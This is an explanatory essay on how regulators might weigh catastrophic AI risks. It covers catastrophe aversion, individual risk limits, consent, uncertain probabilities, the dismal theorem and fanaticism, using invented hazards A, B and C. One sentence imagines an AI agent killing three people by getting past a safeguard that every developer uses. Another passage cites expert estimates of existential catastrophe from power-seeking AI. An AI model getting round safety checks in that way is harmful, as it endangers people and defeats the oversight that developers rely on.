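For the most powerful systems, both delay and deployment could lead to a great many deaths. About three million Americans die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 300,000 deaths, more than Shulman and Thornley's whole package would prevent on their cautious inputs. To offset this, the delay would have to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.16 percentage points. The comparison is rough, since many of the 300,000 would be old and would lose fewer years of life than the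 average victim of a catastrophe, but it shows that neither delay nor deployment is the right choice by default.

Jones's model of safety spending leaves this trade-off out, because it assumes that AI will go ahead and covers only how much to spend on making it safer. It therefore can't be used to justify a pause. Jones considered whether to go ahead at all in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which assumes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. Someone who values extra consumption highly would accept a risk as large as one in three. If extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer, which Jones thinks more plausible, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even that more cautious person would accept a risk of around 25%, because dying of cancer is as bad as dying because of AI.

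A company can choose which losses its safety research imposes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. The computing power for more safety research can come from customers, who lose services now, or from capability research, which delays better services. Taking it from capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but it exposes the world for longer to the risks at each level of ability.

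Whether a laboratory should take computing power for safety research from customers or from capability research depends on how much more valuable its services will be once it reaches the frontier. If the gain is large, delay loses a lot of value, so the computing power should come from customers. If the gain is below a certain threshold, some should come from capability research too. In Gan's baseline case, taking all of it from customers and using most of it early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger is greater. That is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research. If the model is roughly right, safety research can deliver much of its benefit without delaying more capable AI, which strengthens the cost-benefit case for it.

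In Gan's model, a regulator sets a budget for lost services and then makes the risk as low as that budget allows. This avoids putting a price on lives, and at probabilities this high it is probably wiser than using the value of a statistical life. If the catastrophe killed everyone and each life were valued at $10 million, an 11-percentage-point cut in the risk would be worth $1.1 million to each person, about 13 times American GDP per person. Most people could not pay that, and a test that used the figure would approve almost any safeguard, whatever its cost.

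## Allowing for the size of a disaster and for who bears the risk

Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the invented safeguards against hazards B and C are worth the same, because each prevents 0.9 expected deaths a year. A regulator might still want to pay more for the safeguard against C if it considers a million deaths at once worse than a thousand disasters that kill a thousand people each. Economists call this preference catastrophe aversion. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines it by comparing patterns of deaths that have the same average. The pattern with the wider spread is more catastrophic, so C is more catastrophic than B. A catastrophe-averse regulator prefers the narrower spread, a catastrophe-accepting one prefers the wider spread, and a neutral one is indifferent.

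### Whether deaths are worse when they come together

The case for neutrality is that each life counts equally, however many other people die on the same day. Suppose B and C threaten the same people, and a regulator could remove C only by making B three times as frequent. Expected deaths would rise from two a year to three, so everyone's chance of being killed would go up by half. Anyone who cared only about staying alive would object, but a regulator with a strong enough aversion to large disasters would go ahead. Rheinberger and Treich make the general point that a rule based only on each person's prospects is always neutral about catastrophes. Rules that allow for catastrophe aversion can reject a change that everybody prefers.

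People may even have a reason to prefer the larger accident. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they split up, one of them dies, and if they fly together, there is a 1 in 4 chance that they all die. Each person's risk is 25% either way, but flying together almost removes the prospect of bereavement, and Schelling thought society should encourage them to do so. This reasoning does not extend well to a whole society. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody bereaved, but few people would worry less about extinction for that reason.

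The case for aversion to large disasters is that a society can recover from a thousand separate deaths because its hospitals, courts and food supply keep working, but a million deaths in one epidemic might stop them. Rheinberger and Treich give the examples of a large asteroid strike, after which the courts would probably not operate, and of the Maldives, which could not fully insure against its islands sinking.

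Some of the harm this argument describes belongs in the estimate of deaths. If the collapse of the hospitals would kill another 500,000 people, C's toll is 1.5 million and its expected deaths are 1.5 a year. An analyst who corrects the toll and also adds a weight for the same collapse counts those deaths twice. The weight should cover only losses other than lives and money.

One such loss might be security. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* compares two societies that are identical except that meteors surround one and could destroy it at any moment. The safer society may seem better even if no meteor ever strikes. But the example doesn't isolate the effect of spread, because the threatened society also has more expected deaths.

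The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted by Rheinberger and Treich, compares three environmental problems. One will certainly kill 200 people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and a third has a 1 in a million chance of killing 200 million. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case. Sunstein would give priority to the third, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. This argument is persuasive at 200 million deaths, where the survivors would lose most of what made their country work, but much less so at 200 or even 1,000.

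Extinction needs separate treatment. An event that killed all eight billion people would kill only about 1% more than one that killed 7.9 billion, so any weight that rises smoothly with the number of deaths makes the two nearly equal. But extinction would also prevent everything that the smaller disaster's hundred million survivors and their descendants could have done. The judge Richard Posner estimated the cost of extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion by multiplying 12 billion people by an inflated value of $28 million each. Others think even that is far too low. A regulator who thinks extinction is a different kind of loss would do better to value it separately than to hide that judgement in a higher price for each death.

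### What people say in surveys

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones. Most surveys since then have found the opposite. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich collected, 13 indicate catastrophe acceptance, three indicate aversion and three are mixed.

*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) drew on several studies, including one in which several hundred students chose between reducing the frequency of accidents that kill one person and of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though, according to Rheinberger and Treich, reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

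Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, studied attitudes to the London Underground. Of 222 people, only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Only 23% preferred to spend a fixed safety budget on preventing large accidents. The results supported valuing safety on the Underground well above safety on the roads, but entirely because of control, voluntariness and responsibility, not the possibility of a large accident. For AI, this is better evidence for giving extra weight to risks that people have not chosen than for giving it to large ones.

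Some of the exceptions resemble AI risks more closely. One survey of attitudes to electricity generation found catastrophe aversion towards nuclear accidents that would kill 4,000 to 20,000 people. Participants focused on the size of the accident and paid little attention to its probability. In another study, 22 senior French officials were strongly averse to accidents with 100 or 1,000 deaths, though their responsibility for local safety may have affected their answers. A Swedish survey found that the public preferred preventing frequent single deaths, while about 40% of administrators took each side and 20% were undecided.

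This evidence is of little use to a regulator assessing hazard C. Most of the studies involve fewer than 1,000 people at risk, and no modern country would collapse from losing that many. The answers also depend on the wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people, and a health programme can either save 200 for certain or gamble on saving everyone. When the question described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. When it described them as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. In a later version that mentioned both deaths and lives saved, 43% chose the certain option.

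Participants may also have been judging who was to blame. In one study of road accidents, they said afterwards that the authorities should be held responsible for a series of small accidents, whereas a rare large one was a random act. That is a reasonable view of fault, but it doesn't show that the deaths in the large accident matter less.

Slovic and colleagues concluded that formulas based on the number of deaths alone are not well enough justified to use, partly because an accident is also a signal of future trouble. If an AI agent killed three people by getting past a safeguard that every developer uses, that might matter more to society than a warehouse fire that killed thirty, because the same failure could happen again wherever that safeguard is used. A regulator could allow for this by revising the estimated frequency of later accidents, without giving special weight to size.

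British rail operators used to spend three times as much to prevent a death in a major catastrophic accident as in a smaller one, until the industry's safety board told them in 2003 that they could stop. *Biased statistic leads to less spending for severe railway accidents* reports that this cut spending by more than £3.5 million, to £1.8 million per life saved. The engineering professor Philip Thomas objects that the government had filtered survey results through a statistic biased towards low values. Applying the old factor of three to hazard B would raise its safeguard's benefit-cost ratio from 0.45 to 1.35, which would reverse the verdict on the safeguard.

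### Putting a weight on size

A regulator can weight an accident by its death toll, counting n deaths as n^γ single deaths. If γ is 1, every death counts equally. A value above 1 gives each death more weight in larger accidents (catastrophe aversion), and a value below 1 gives it less (catastrophe acceptance). The table multiplies each hypothetical hazard's frequency by its weighted death toll.

| Value of γ | Hazard A | Hazard B | Hazard C |
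|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 3.9 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 15.8 |
| 2 | 25 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The first value, 0.84, comes from Rheinberger's survey about road accidents that killed only a few people each, so it is no guide to a million deaths. At the other end of the table, C is a thousand times as bad as B and 40,000 times as bad as A.

C ranks above A when γ exceeds about 1.13, and B ranks above A when it exceeds about 1.30. Changing γ from 1.1 to 1.2 therefore changes which hazard ranks first, but no survey could measure people's attitude to a million deaths precisely enough to tell those values apart. The slope of a limit line creates a similar problem.

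Rheinberger and Treich describe a proposal to use the weighted total in a cost-benefit test as well, by multiplying it by the value of a statistical life. With γ at 1.2 and a value of $10 million, B's safeguard would be worth about $36 million a year, easily justifying its $20 million cost. C's safeguard would be worth about $143 million a year, against a cost of $5 million. With this method, the regulator at least has to state the weight openly, where others can argue about it.

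### The Dutch rule for spread

The Dutch flood-defence committee's national limit, E + kσ ≤ 100β, penalises spread. A regulator can apply it to each of the three hazards, using the committee's value of 3 for k. If events that each kill n people occur at random f times a year on average, the variance in yearly deaths is f × n², so σ is n√f.

| Hazard (invented) | Expected deaths, E | Standard deviation, σ | E + 3σ |
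|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| B | 1 | 31.6 | 96 |
| C | 1 | 1,000 | 3,001 |

The limit is 100 when the policy factor β is 1, so A and B pass and C fails by a factor of 30. B passes narrowly and would fail if k were 3.2. The unsquared variance formula in TU Delft's textbook would give B and C the same score of 4, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

The choice of β matters more than k. The committee took its values of β from accident statistics, on the theory that people's behaviour reveals what they find acceptable. Mountain climbing gets 100, riding a motorcycle 10, driving a car 1, flooding 0.1, and living near a factory or a liquefied-gas station 0.01. Setting β at 1 therefore treats the risk from AI like the risk from driving. At 0.1 the limit falls to 10 and all three hazards fail, while at 100 all three pass. The theory is doubtful, since people may put up with a risk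 they can't afford to avoid.

The figure of 100 was meant for the Netherlands, which has about 17 million people in TU Delft's example. If a country of 340 million multiplied that figure by 20 to match its population, the limit with β at 1 would be 2,000, and C would still fail.

The rule gives great weight to avoiding C. A thousand-death disaster that happened every 19 months would have the same score as C, 3,001, but it would cause about 630 expected deaths a year instead of one. A regulator who picked the hazard with the lowest score could therefore accept hundreds more deaths a year to avoid an event that will probably not happen in the next hundred thousand years. The rule may be defensible as a cap on what a country tolerates, but it is hard to defend as a way of ranking hazards.

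### Limits on each person's risk

A regulator who cares about who bears a risk can limit the risk to each individual. HSE's upper limit is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the good of society as a whole.

These limits hardly affect hazard C. If its risk is spread evenly over 340 million people, roughly the US population, C adds about 3 in a billion to each person's annual risk of death. This is more than 300 times below the 1 in a million that HSE calls broadly acceptable. A hazard spread this widely would have to kill an average of 34,000 people a year to reach the upper limit.

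Individual limits constrain events that would kill nearly everyone, because each person's risk is then about the same as the probability of the event. Under the British limit, the probability of human extinction could be at most 1 in 10,000 a year. Jones's baseline assumption, a 1% chance over ten years that AI kills everyone, is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or ten times the limit. Anyone who accepts that assumption can call the risk intolerable without any special theory about large disasters. The Dutch formula for individual risk, β × 1 in 10,000, is stricter for people who neither choose a risk nor benefit from it. Their β is 0.01, so the limit is 1 in a million a year, and Jones's figure is a thousand times that.

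The result also depends on which people the analyst considers. Suppose hazard B is a long blackout, and all its victims come from a group of 50,000 people who rely on electrical medical equipment at home. With one expected death a year, each faces an annual risk of 1 in 50,000. That is below the British upper limit but 20 times the broadly acceptable level. Averaging the risk over the whole country would make it look negligible. HSE usually assesses the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard, and for B that person should be somebody on a ventilator.

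A low average risk can hide a higher risk to some people, as HSE found with domestic gas. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain, which is below the broadly acceptable level. But some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded with firm enforcement and a publicity campaign, despite the low average.

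### When equal shares make disasters larger

In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that sharing risk equally conflicts with avoiding large disasters. Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe. If each instead faces an independent 50% risk, the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 1 in 4 chance that both die. A regulator who wants to avoid large disasters would therefore have to prefer the first arrangement, even though it puts all the risk on one person.

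The same thing happens in a larger group. If people face independent risks p₁, p₂ and so on, the variance of the number of deaths is

Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = E − Σpᵢ²

With expected deaths, E, held fixed, equal risks make the last term as small as possible and the variance as large as possible.

Most people seem to choose to share risk equally. In an experiment that Rheinberger and Treich describe, 53 participants had to divide too little serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each islander with a 10% risk of death, or give the 50 northerners a double dose, leaving them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with a 15% risk. Either way, the expected number of deaths was ten. All but one participant chose equal doses.

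Rheinberger and Treich count this among the 13 results in favour of catastrophe acceptance, because equal doses give the wider spread of deaths. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with the other option, and nobody would notice that difference. Participants' choices almost perfectly matched their views of which option was fairer, so at least this result is better evidence about fairness than about attitudes to catastrophe.

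Keeney assumes in his proof that each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. If so, a hazard with one expected death a year can't have a standard deviation above 1, whereas C's is 1,000. Catastrophes like C are so large because one cause kills many people together. If C always killed a million people, it could threaten everyone in a city of a million, at a risk of 1 in a million a year each, or strike people at random across a country of 340 million, at 3 in a billion each. The second case spreads the risk more equally without making the disaster larger. Rheinberger and Treich note that the conflict extends to some dependent risks, but a regulator shouldn't assume that it applies to every AI hazard.

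A version of the conflict could still arise when a company releases an AI model in stages. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that would kill 100 people in each region where it is released. If the company releases it in ten regions at once, everyone shares the risk and 1,000 people could die. If it starts with one region and withdraws the model if the fault appears, at most 100 people die. People in the first region are no worse off than under a general release, and everyone else is safer. A regulator who insisted on equal risk would forbid this. It would be better to allow staged releases and have the company change which region goes first each time.

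### Why unlikely deaths get less protection

Even a regulator who is neutral about catastrophes may have to correct for a tendency to neglect them. *Underprotection of unpredictable statistical lives compared to predictable ones* (Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt, 2016) argues that people usually take less care to prevent deaths from unlikely events than to prevent the same expected number of deaths from frequent ones. Hazard A's deaths are predictable, at about five every year, but C kills nobody in almost every year, so a regulator may neglect it.

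The Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt was a researcher, summarised two of the reasons. Low probabilities are hard to estimate, and decision-makers can have rational incentives to neglect small risks. For example, a manager who refuses to pay for C's safeguard sees the savings in the next set of accounts, but has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing the disaster within ten years.

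A company's limited ability to pay adds to the problem. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and would have to pay $10 million for each death it caused. A disaster from B would cost it $10 billion, which it could pay. A disaster from C would cost $10 trillion, but the company can lose only $50 billion, so its expected liability is $50,000 a year, compared with $10 million of expected harm. C's safeguard would cost the company $5 million and save it only $45,000 a year. Lipsitch and colleagues treat this kind of underprotection as a market failure that may need regulation. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that a government can require hazardous firms to buy insurance, which restores some of the incentive by giving the insurer a reason to monitor them. An insurer could not pay $10 trillion either, so this remedy works better for B than for C.

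Sunstein has also argued the opposite, that rich countries spend too much on preventing unlikely disasters because politicians respond to public fear. Both views can be right about different hazards. Wiener's explanation is that people overestimate rare events they can easily picture, such as plane crashes, and ignore events that nobody remembers. People might go from ignoring the risk of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid to overestimating it after a single well-publicised case.

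Teaching people to calculate expected harm may not be enough to correct the neglect. In one experiment in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by its harm, using examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands of people. The training did not lead them to give higher priority to preventing human extinction. They may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, or they may have understood the calculation and rejected it as a guide.

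### People who never agreed to the risk

Somebody who uses an AI model benefits from it and can stop using it, but a person who dies in an epidemic it helped to start may never have heard of the model. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) recommends asking how a risk is distributed among those who take it, those who benefit and those who suffer, and having each party say which distribution of risks and benefits it considers just.

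Risk limits roughly allow for consent. HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, and the Dutch policy factor β makes the limit for a factory's neighbours 10,000 times stricter than for mountaineers. One AI system may need several values of β, because its developers, its users and bystanders have agreed to different things. A regulator could assess the risk to bystanders separately and apply the strictest value to them. It could not require every bystander's consent, because a single refusal would then stop almost any technology. HSE asks only whether society as a whole will live with a risk, so some of the people exposed may still object.

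The Health Council suggests that compensation may have a role where a risk is unfairly distributed. For C, at $10 million per statistical life, a person with a 1 in 340 million yearly chance of death would be owed about 3 cents a year. A company's paying someone 3 cents seems a poor reason to say that they have agreed to a risk of mass death.

The Council also warns that when people shift a risk onto other parts of the world or onto future generations, they lose an important motive for reducing it. A national regulator may likewise have less motive to reduce risks to people abroad. British ministers could judge whether the British public would tolerate a hazard, but an epidemic would also kill people who have no vote in Britain. A limit on individual risk could protect those people if the regulator applied it to everyone exposed, wherever they live. The regulator would then have to estimate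 risks in countries where hospitals are scarcer and the same outbreak would kill a larger share of the population.

A cost-benefit test usually depends on what people would pay for safety, and poorer people can pay less. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, define the value of a safety improvement as the total that the affected people would pay for it, "possibly with distributional weights applied". Suppose half of C's victims live in a rich country, where the value of a statistical life is $10 million, and half live in a country with a tenth of the income, where it is $1 million. The average is $5.5 million, so C's safeguard is worth $4.95 million a year, which is less than its $5 million cost, and it fails the test. If the regulator weights each dollar in inverse proportion to the income of the person who would pay it, a dollar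 in the poorer country counts ten times as much. The average rises to $10 million, and the safeguard passes with a benefit-cost ratio of 1.8.

A single value for every life would give the same result. *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Sunstein, 2023) reports that the US government already uses a uniform value for Americans. Supporters say this treats people as equals and takes harm to the poor as seriously as harm to the rich, but others strongly object. A high uniform value could also make poor people buy more safety than they want, at the expense of food or housing, if they had to pay for the safeguard themselves. This matters less for C, where a developer in a rich country would probably pay.

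Future people are harder to include in either test. Shulman and Thornley showed that a government can justify a good deal of spending without counting them. To count them, it has to choose a weight for people who may never exist and a discount rate low enough that they still affect the total. An F-N curve counts only deaths, so it leaves out people who would never be born because of a catastrophe.

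A yearly limit gives each generation the same protection, but the risk to humanity adds up over generations. If the chance of extinction stayed at the British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total chance would be about 1% over a century, 10% over a thousand years and 63% over ten thousand. At 1 in a million a year, it would take ten thousand years to reach 1%. A regulator who wants humanity to last that long therefore needs a much stricter limit on extinction risk than people alive today would need to protect themselves.

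## Deciding when the probabilities are uncertain

Hazard C's frequency of 1 in 1 million a year could be the average of two very different estimates. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that the true frequency is 1 in 100 million and 10% confident that it is 1 in 100,000. The mean is 0.9 × 0.00000001 + 0.1 × 0.00001, or about 1 in 1 million. The less likely estimate contributes 99% of that mean.

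The safeguard against C costs $5 million a year and removes 90% of the risk. The table shows what the safeguard is worth at each frequency if each death prevented is valued at $10 million. It also shows how C compares with the example's two limit lines.

| Frequency of C (invented) | Harm prevented per year | Benefit-cost ratio | Ratio to neutral limit | Ratio to steep limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
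| 1 in 100 million (90% confidence) | $90,000 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 100 |
| About 1 in 1 million (mean) | $9.1 million | 1.8 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (10% confidence) | $90 million | 18 | 1 | 100,000 |

The safeguard is worth buying if judged by the mean, but there is a 90% chance that the regulator would be spending $5 million a year to prevent $90,000 of harm.

C fails the steep line in every row, so a regulator who accepts that line can forbid C without determining its frequency, even though the cost-benefit ratio varies a thousandfold. C is far below the neutral line on the likelier estimate but only just reaches it on the worse one, so C would fail if that estimate were slightly higher.

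The cost-benefit test can also be the more robust of the two. C's safeguard would be worth buying in every row if it cost $50,000 a year, and in none if it cost $100 million. More work on C's frequency is useful only if some plausible estimate would change the decision.

### Testing the mean, the median or a high percentile

A regulator has to decide which estimate of the frequency to compare with the limit. The British line, extended to a million deaths, is 1 in 100 million a year. C passes if the regulator uses the median, which is exactly at the limit. It fails if the regulator uses the mean, which is 100 times the limit, or the 95th percentile, which is 1,000 times the limit. The analyst is at least 95% confident that the true frequency is no higher than the 95th percentile.

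The choice determines who has to produce evidence. If the regulator tests the median, a company only has to show that its system is more likely than not to be within the limit. Serious doubts about the other possibilities don't affect the result, so the company has little reason to investigate them. If the regulator tests the 95th percentile, doubt counts against the company, which would have to bring the probability of C's worse figure down from 10% to 5% or less.

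Even then, a percentile test ignores how bad the figures beyond the chosen percentile are. If the company reduced the probability of the worse figure to 4%, C would pass at the 95th percentile, but its mean would still be 41 times the British limit. The mean can therefore be the stricter test. For a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean exceeds the 95th percentile whenever the 95th percentile is more than about 220 times the median. Estimates for a hazard like C could easily be that spread out.

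The best argument for the mean is that it adds up correctly across many hazards. Suppose a country has 1,000 independent hazards like C, each with the same uncertainty about its frequency. About 100 of them would have the worse frequency, so the country should expect a disaster roughly once in 1,000 years. Adding the medians gives once in 100,000 years. The mean is also the right input for a cost-benefit test, because expected deaths rise in proportion to frequency. A regulator who sees the limit as a promise to the public may still prefer a high percentile, since people who want assurance may not be satisfied with an average.

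One compromise is to discard the extremes before averaging. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) studies a similar problem, in which an agent must act on several moral theories, some of which it considers very unlikely. Under expected value, an extreme theory with 1% credence can dominate the choice. Taking the median prevents this completely, and a trimmed mean prevents it to some extent. For C, trimming 5% from each end gives about 1 in 1.8 million, but trimming 10% removes the worse estimate and gives 1 in 100 million. A regulator would need a good reason to choose one trim over the other.

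Sometimes the choice of test makes no difference. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* fitted a distribution to estimates from experts who had reviewed a report on power-seeking AI. The median reviewer's answers implied a 9.15% chance of an existential catastrophe by about 2070. In the fitted distribution, about 10% of experts put the chance above 17% and about 5% above 27%. The median works out to roughly 0.2% a year over the period. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would be about 20 times Britain's upper limit on individual risk, so a regulator who believed these experts would reach the same verdict with any of the three tests.

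### When the calculation may be wrong

A very low calculated risk is suspect for another reason. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

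where the vertical bar means "given". In their example, a report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only 1 in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the likeliest explanation by far would be a mistake in the report.

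A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal examined papers as closely as the top ones do, and many errors never lead to a retraction. In their account, an argument can rest on a wrong theory, apply a good theory through a bad model, or get the arithmetic wrong. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each error gives the chance that the argument is sound.

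Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* offers the Manhattan Project as an example to AI developers. In 1942 its physicists asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere, correctly calculated that it could not, and went ahead with the first test three years later. But in 1954 American weapons designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons for the Castle Bravo test and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Ord and colleagues cite the test as an example of a bad model in a hard science, used by people who knew the stakes were high.

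Their main example is particle colliders. An influential study put the risk that an American collider would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion a year. The study's argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers found a flaw in the study. It had relied on the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. The corrected estimate was even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion a year.

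One objection is that a flawed argument could as easily have overstated the risk as understated it. This is true of most estimates, but when the calculated figure is close to zero, almost any other figure is higher. Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, with no plausible mechanism either way, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out.

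The formula's weak point is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues concede is the hardest term to estimate. In their example, changing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million lowers the overall probability to 2 in a billion, only twice the report's figure. The formula shows that a very low estimate needs support from outside the calculation, but it cannot establish how much higher the true risk is. A second, independent argument for safety helps, because both arguments would have to fail.

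The formula also limits what an AI company can prove. C meets the steep line only if its frequency is below 1 in 10 billion a year. If the company's safety case had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, C's frequency given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 10 million a year. The company would need evidence for that figure from outside the safety case.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that doubts of this kind can make a cost-benefit test break down. His "dismal theorem", developed for climate change, holds that the expected loss from a possible catastrophe can be unlimited. *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) explains the mechanism with a bell curve. If an analyst knows the curve's spread, the probability of an outcome falls very quickly as outcomes become more extreme. If the analyst has to estimate the spread from past observations, the true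 spread might be larger than the estimate. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a curve with "fat tails", in which the probability falls much more slowly. The tails get thinner with more observations but stay fat for any finite number of them.

Fat tails produce an unlimited loss only if the harm grows fast enough. In a simplified version, the chance that people's consumption falls below a fraction c of its present level is proportional to c^a, and the loss of welfare at that level is proportional to 1/c^(η−1). A larger a means thinner tails, and a larger η means stronger aversion to risk. The expected loss is finite only if

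a > η − 1

If η is 3, each further tenfold fall in consumption makes the welfare loss 100 times larger. If each fall is also 1,000 times less likely than the one before, it adds a tenth as much to the expected loss, and the total stays finite. If each is only 50 times less likely, it adds twice as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which fail in a wide range of cases. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, developed the reply by arguing that the theorem requires the loss of welfare to become infinite as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it would hit, but real societies tolerate a tiny risk of ruin when removing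 it is extremely expensive.

Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history, using ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most estimates of a were around 4, though they fell to about 2.3 for the worst collapses. With a at 3, η would have to be at least 4, which Nordhaus considers higher than the risk aversion economists normally observe. These data are reasonable evidence about wars and commodity shocks, from which a country can recover with its neighbours' help, but much weaker evidence about a disaster that struck every country at once.

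Weitzman replies that his main point holds without the infinity, because an analyst who removes it by putting a ceiling on the loss gets a result that depends on the ceiling. Expected deaths from AI cannot be infinite, because only about eight billion people are alive, but a milder form of the problem remains. If an F-N curve falls only fivefold for each tenfold increase in deaths, stopping it at eight billion deaths instead of a million makes expected deaths about 15 times higher, and the whole increase comes from the part of the curve for which there is no evidence.

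Nordhaus suggests checking whether the best policy keeps changing as worse disasters are included in the analysis. A planner who writes a building code for the worst earthquake in 100 years can repeat the analysis for the worst in 1,000 years, then 10,000, and stop when the best code stops changing. The expected loss may keep growing without affecting the policy. For example, if nothing could be done about the very worst outcomes, they would make no difference to the choice. An AI regulator could likewise add increasingly large disasters to the calculation and see whether the list of safeguards worth buying still changes.

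Nordhaus also complained that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over countless possible catastrophes. Weitzman thought only half a dozen or so, including "runaway computer systems", were serious rivals to climate change. Each might deserve its own rough estimate of probabilities and costs, which in his view is about the best anyone can do.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

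The same arithmetic also worries people who don't know the theorem. Homeland Security Newswire complains that once a risk calculation includes human extinction, almost any cost weighed against it becomes tolerable. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that future civilisation might support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^20 would save 10^30 lives on average. Shulman and Thornley wanted governments not to rely on this kind of reasoning.

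Philosophers call the willingness to follow this reasoning "fanaticism", and it is hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features. A version of their argument about harms starts with 1,000 certain deaths. A 99% chance of killing 100,000 people seems worse, and a 98% chance of killing ten million seems worse again. If the deaths keep multiplying as the probability falls, the chain ends with a tiny chance of an immense disaster that seems worse than the 1,000 certain deaths. A "reckless" theory accepts this conclusion. A "timid" theory rejects some step in the chain, so it lets a slight fall in probability outweigh a vast increase in harm. The third option is to accept every step but deny that the final prospect is therefore worse than the first.

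*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts the reckless conclusion because the alternatives also lead to absurdities, such as rankings of options that depend on remote events in ancient Egypt. The simplest alternative is to ignore any probability below some threshold, but a company can evade a threshold as easily as a limit line by splitting one hazard into several. If a regulator ignored hazards rarer than 1 in 2 million a year, a company could escape scrutiny by describing C as four separate hazards of 1 in 4 million each.

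A regulator who counts only living people mostly avoids the paradox. The chain of ever larger disasters ends after three or four steps, at eight billion deaths, with the probability still above 95%. At $10 million each, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, so cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in a trillion is worth $80,000. A government could spend that without neglecting anything else. Tiny probabilities outweigh other priorities when the analyst also counts vast numbers of future people or sets no limit on the loss.

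*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses the worry for AI on different grounds, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". This describes the claims fairly, but the argument only helps someone who already believes them. It doesn't help with C, whose probability is tiny.

### Preparing for the worst case

Some decision rules do not need a best estimate. One is maximin, a relative of the minimax rule for comparing F-N curves, which picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Taken literally, maximin counts against C's safeguard, because the safeguard makes the disaster rarer but does not rule it out. The worst case is a million deaths without the safeguard, and a million deaths plus a $5 million bill with it. Under maximin, the regulator would either save the money or ban the system, whatever its benefits.

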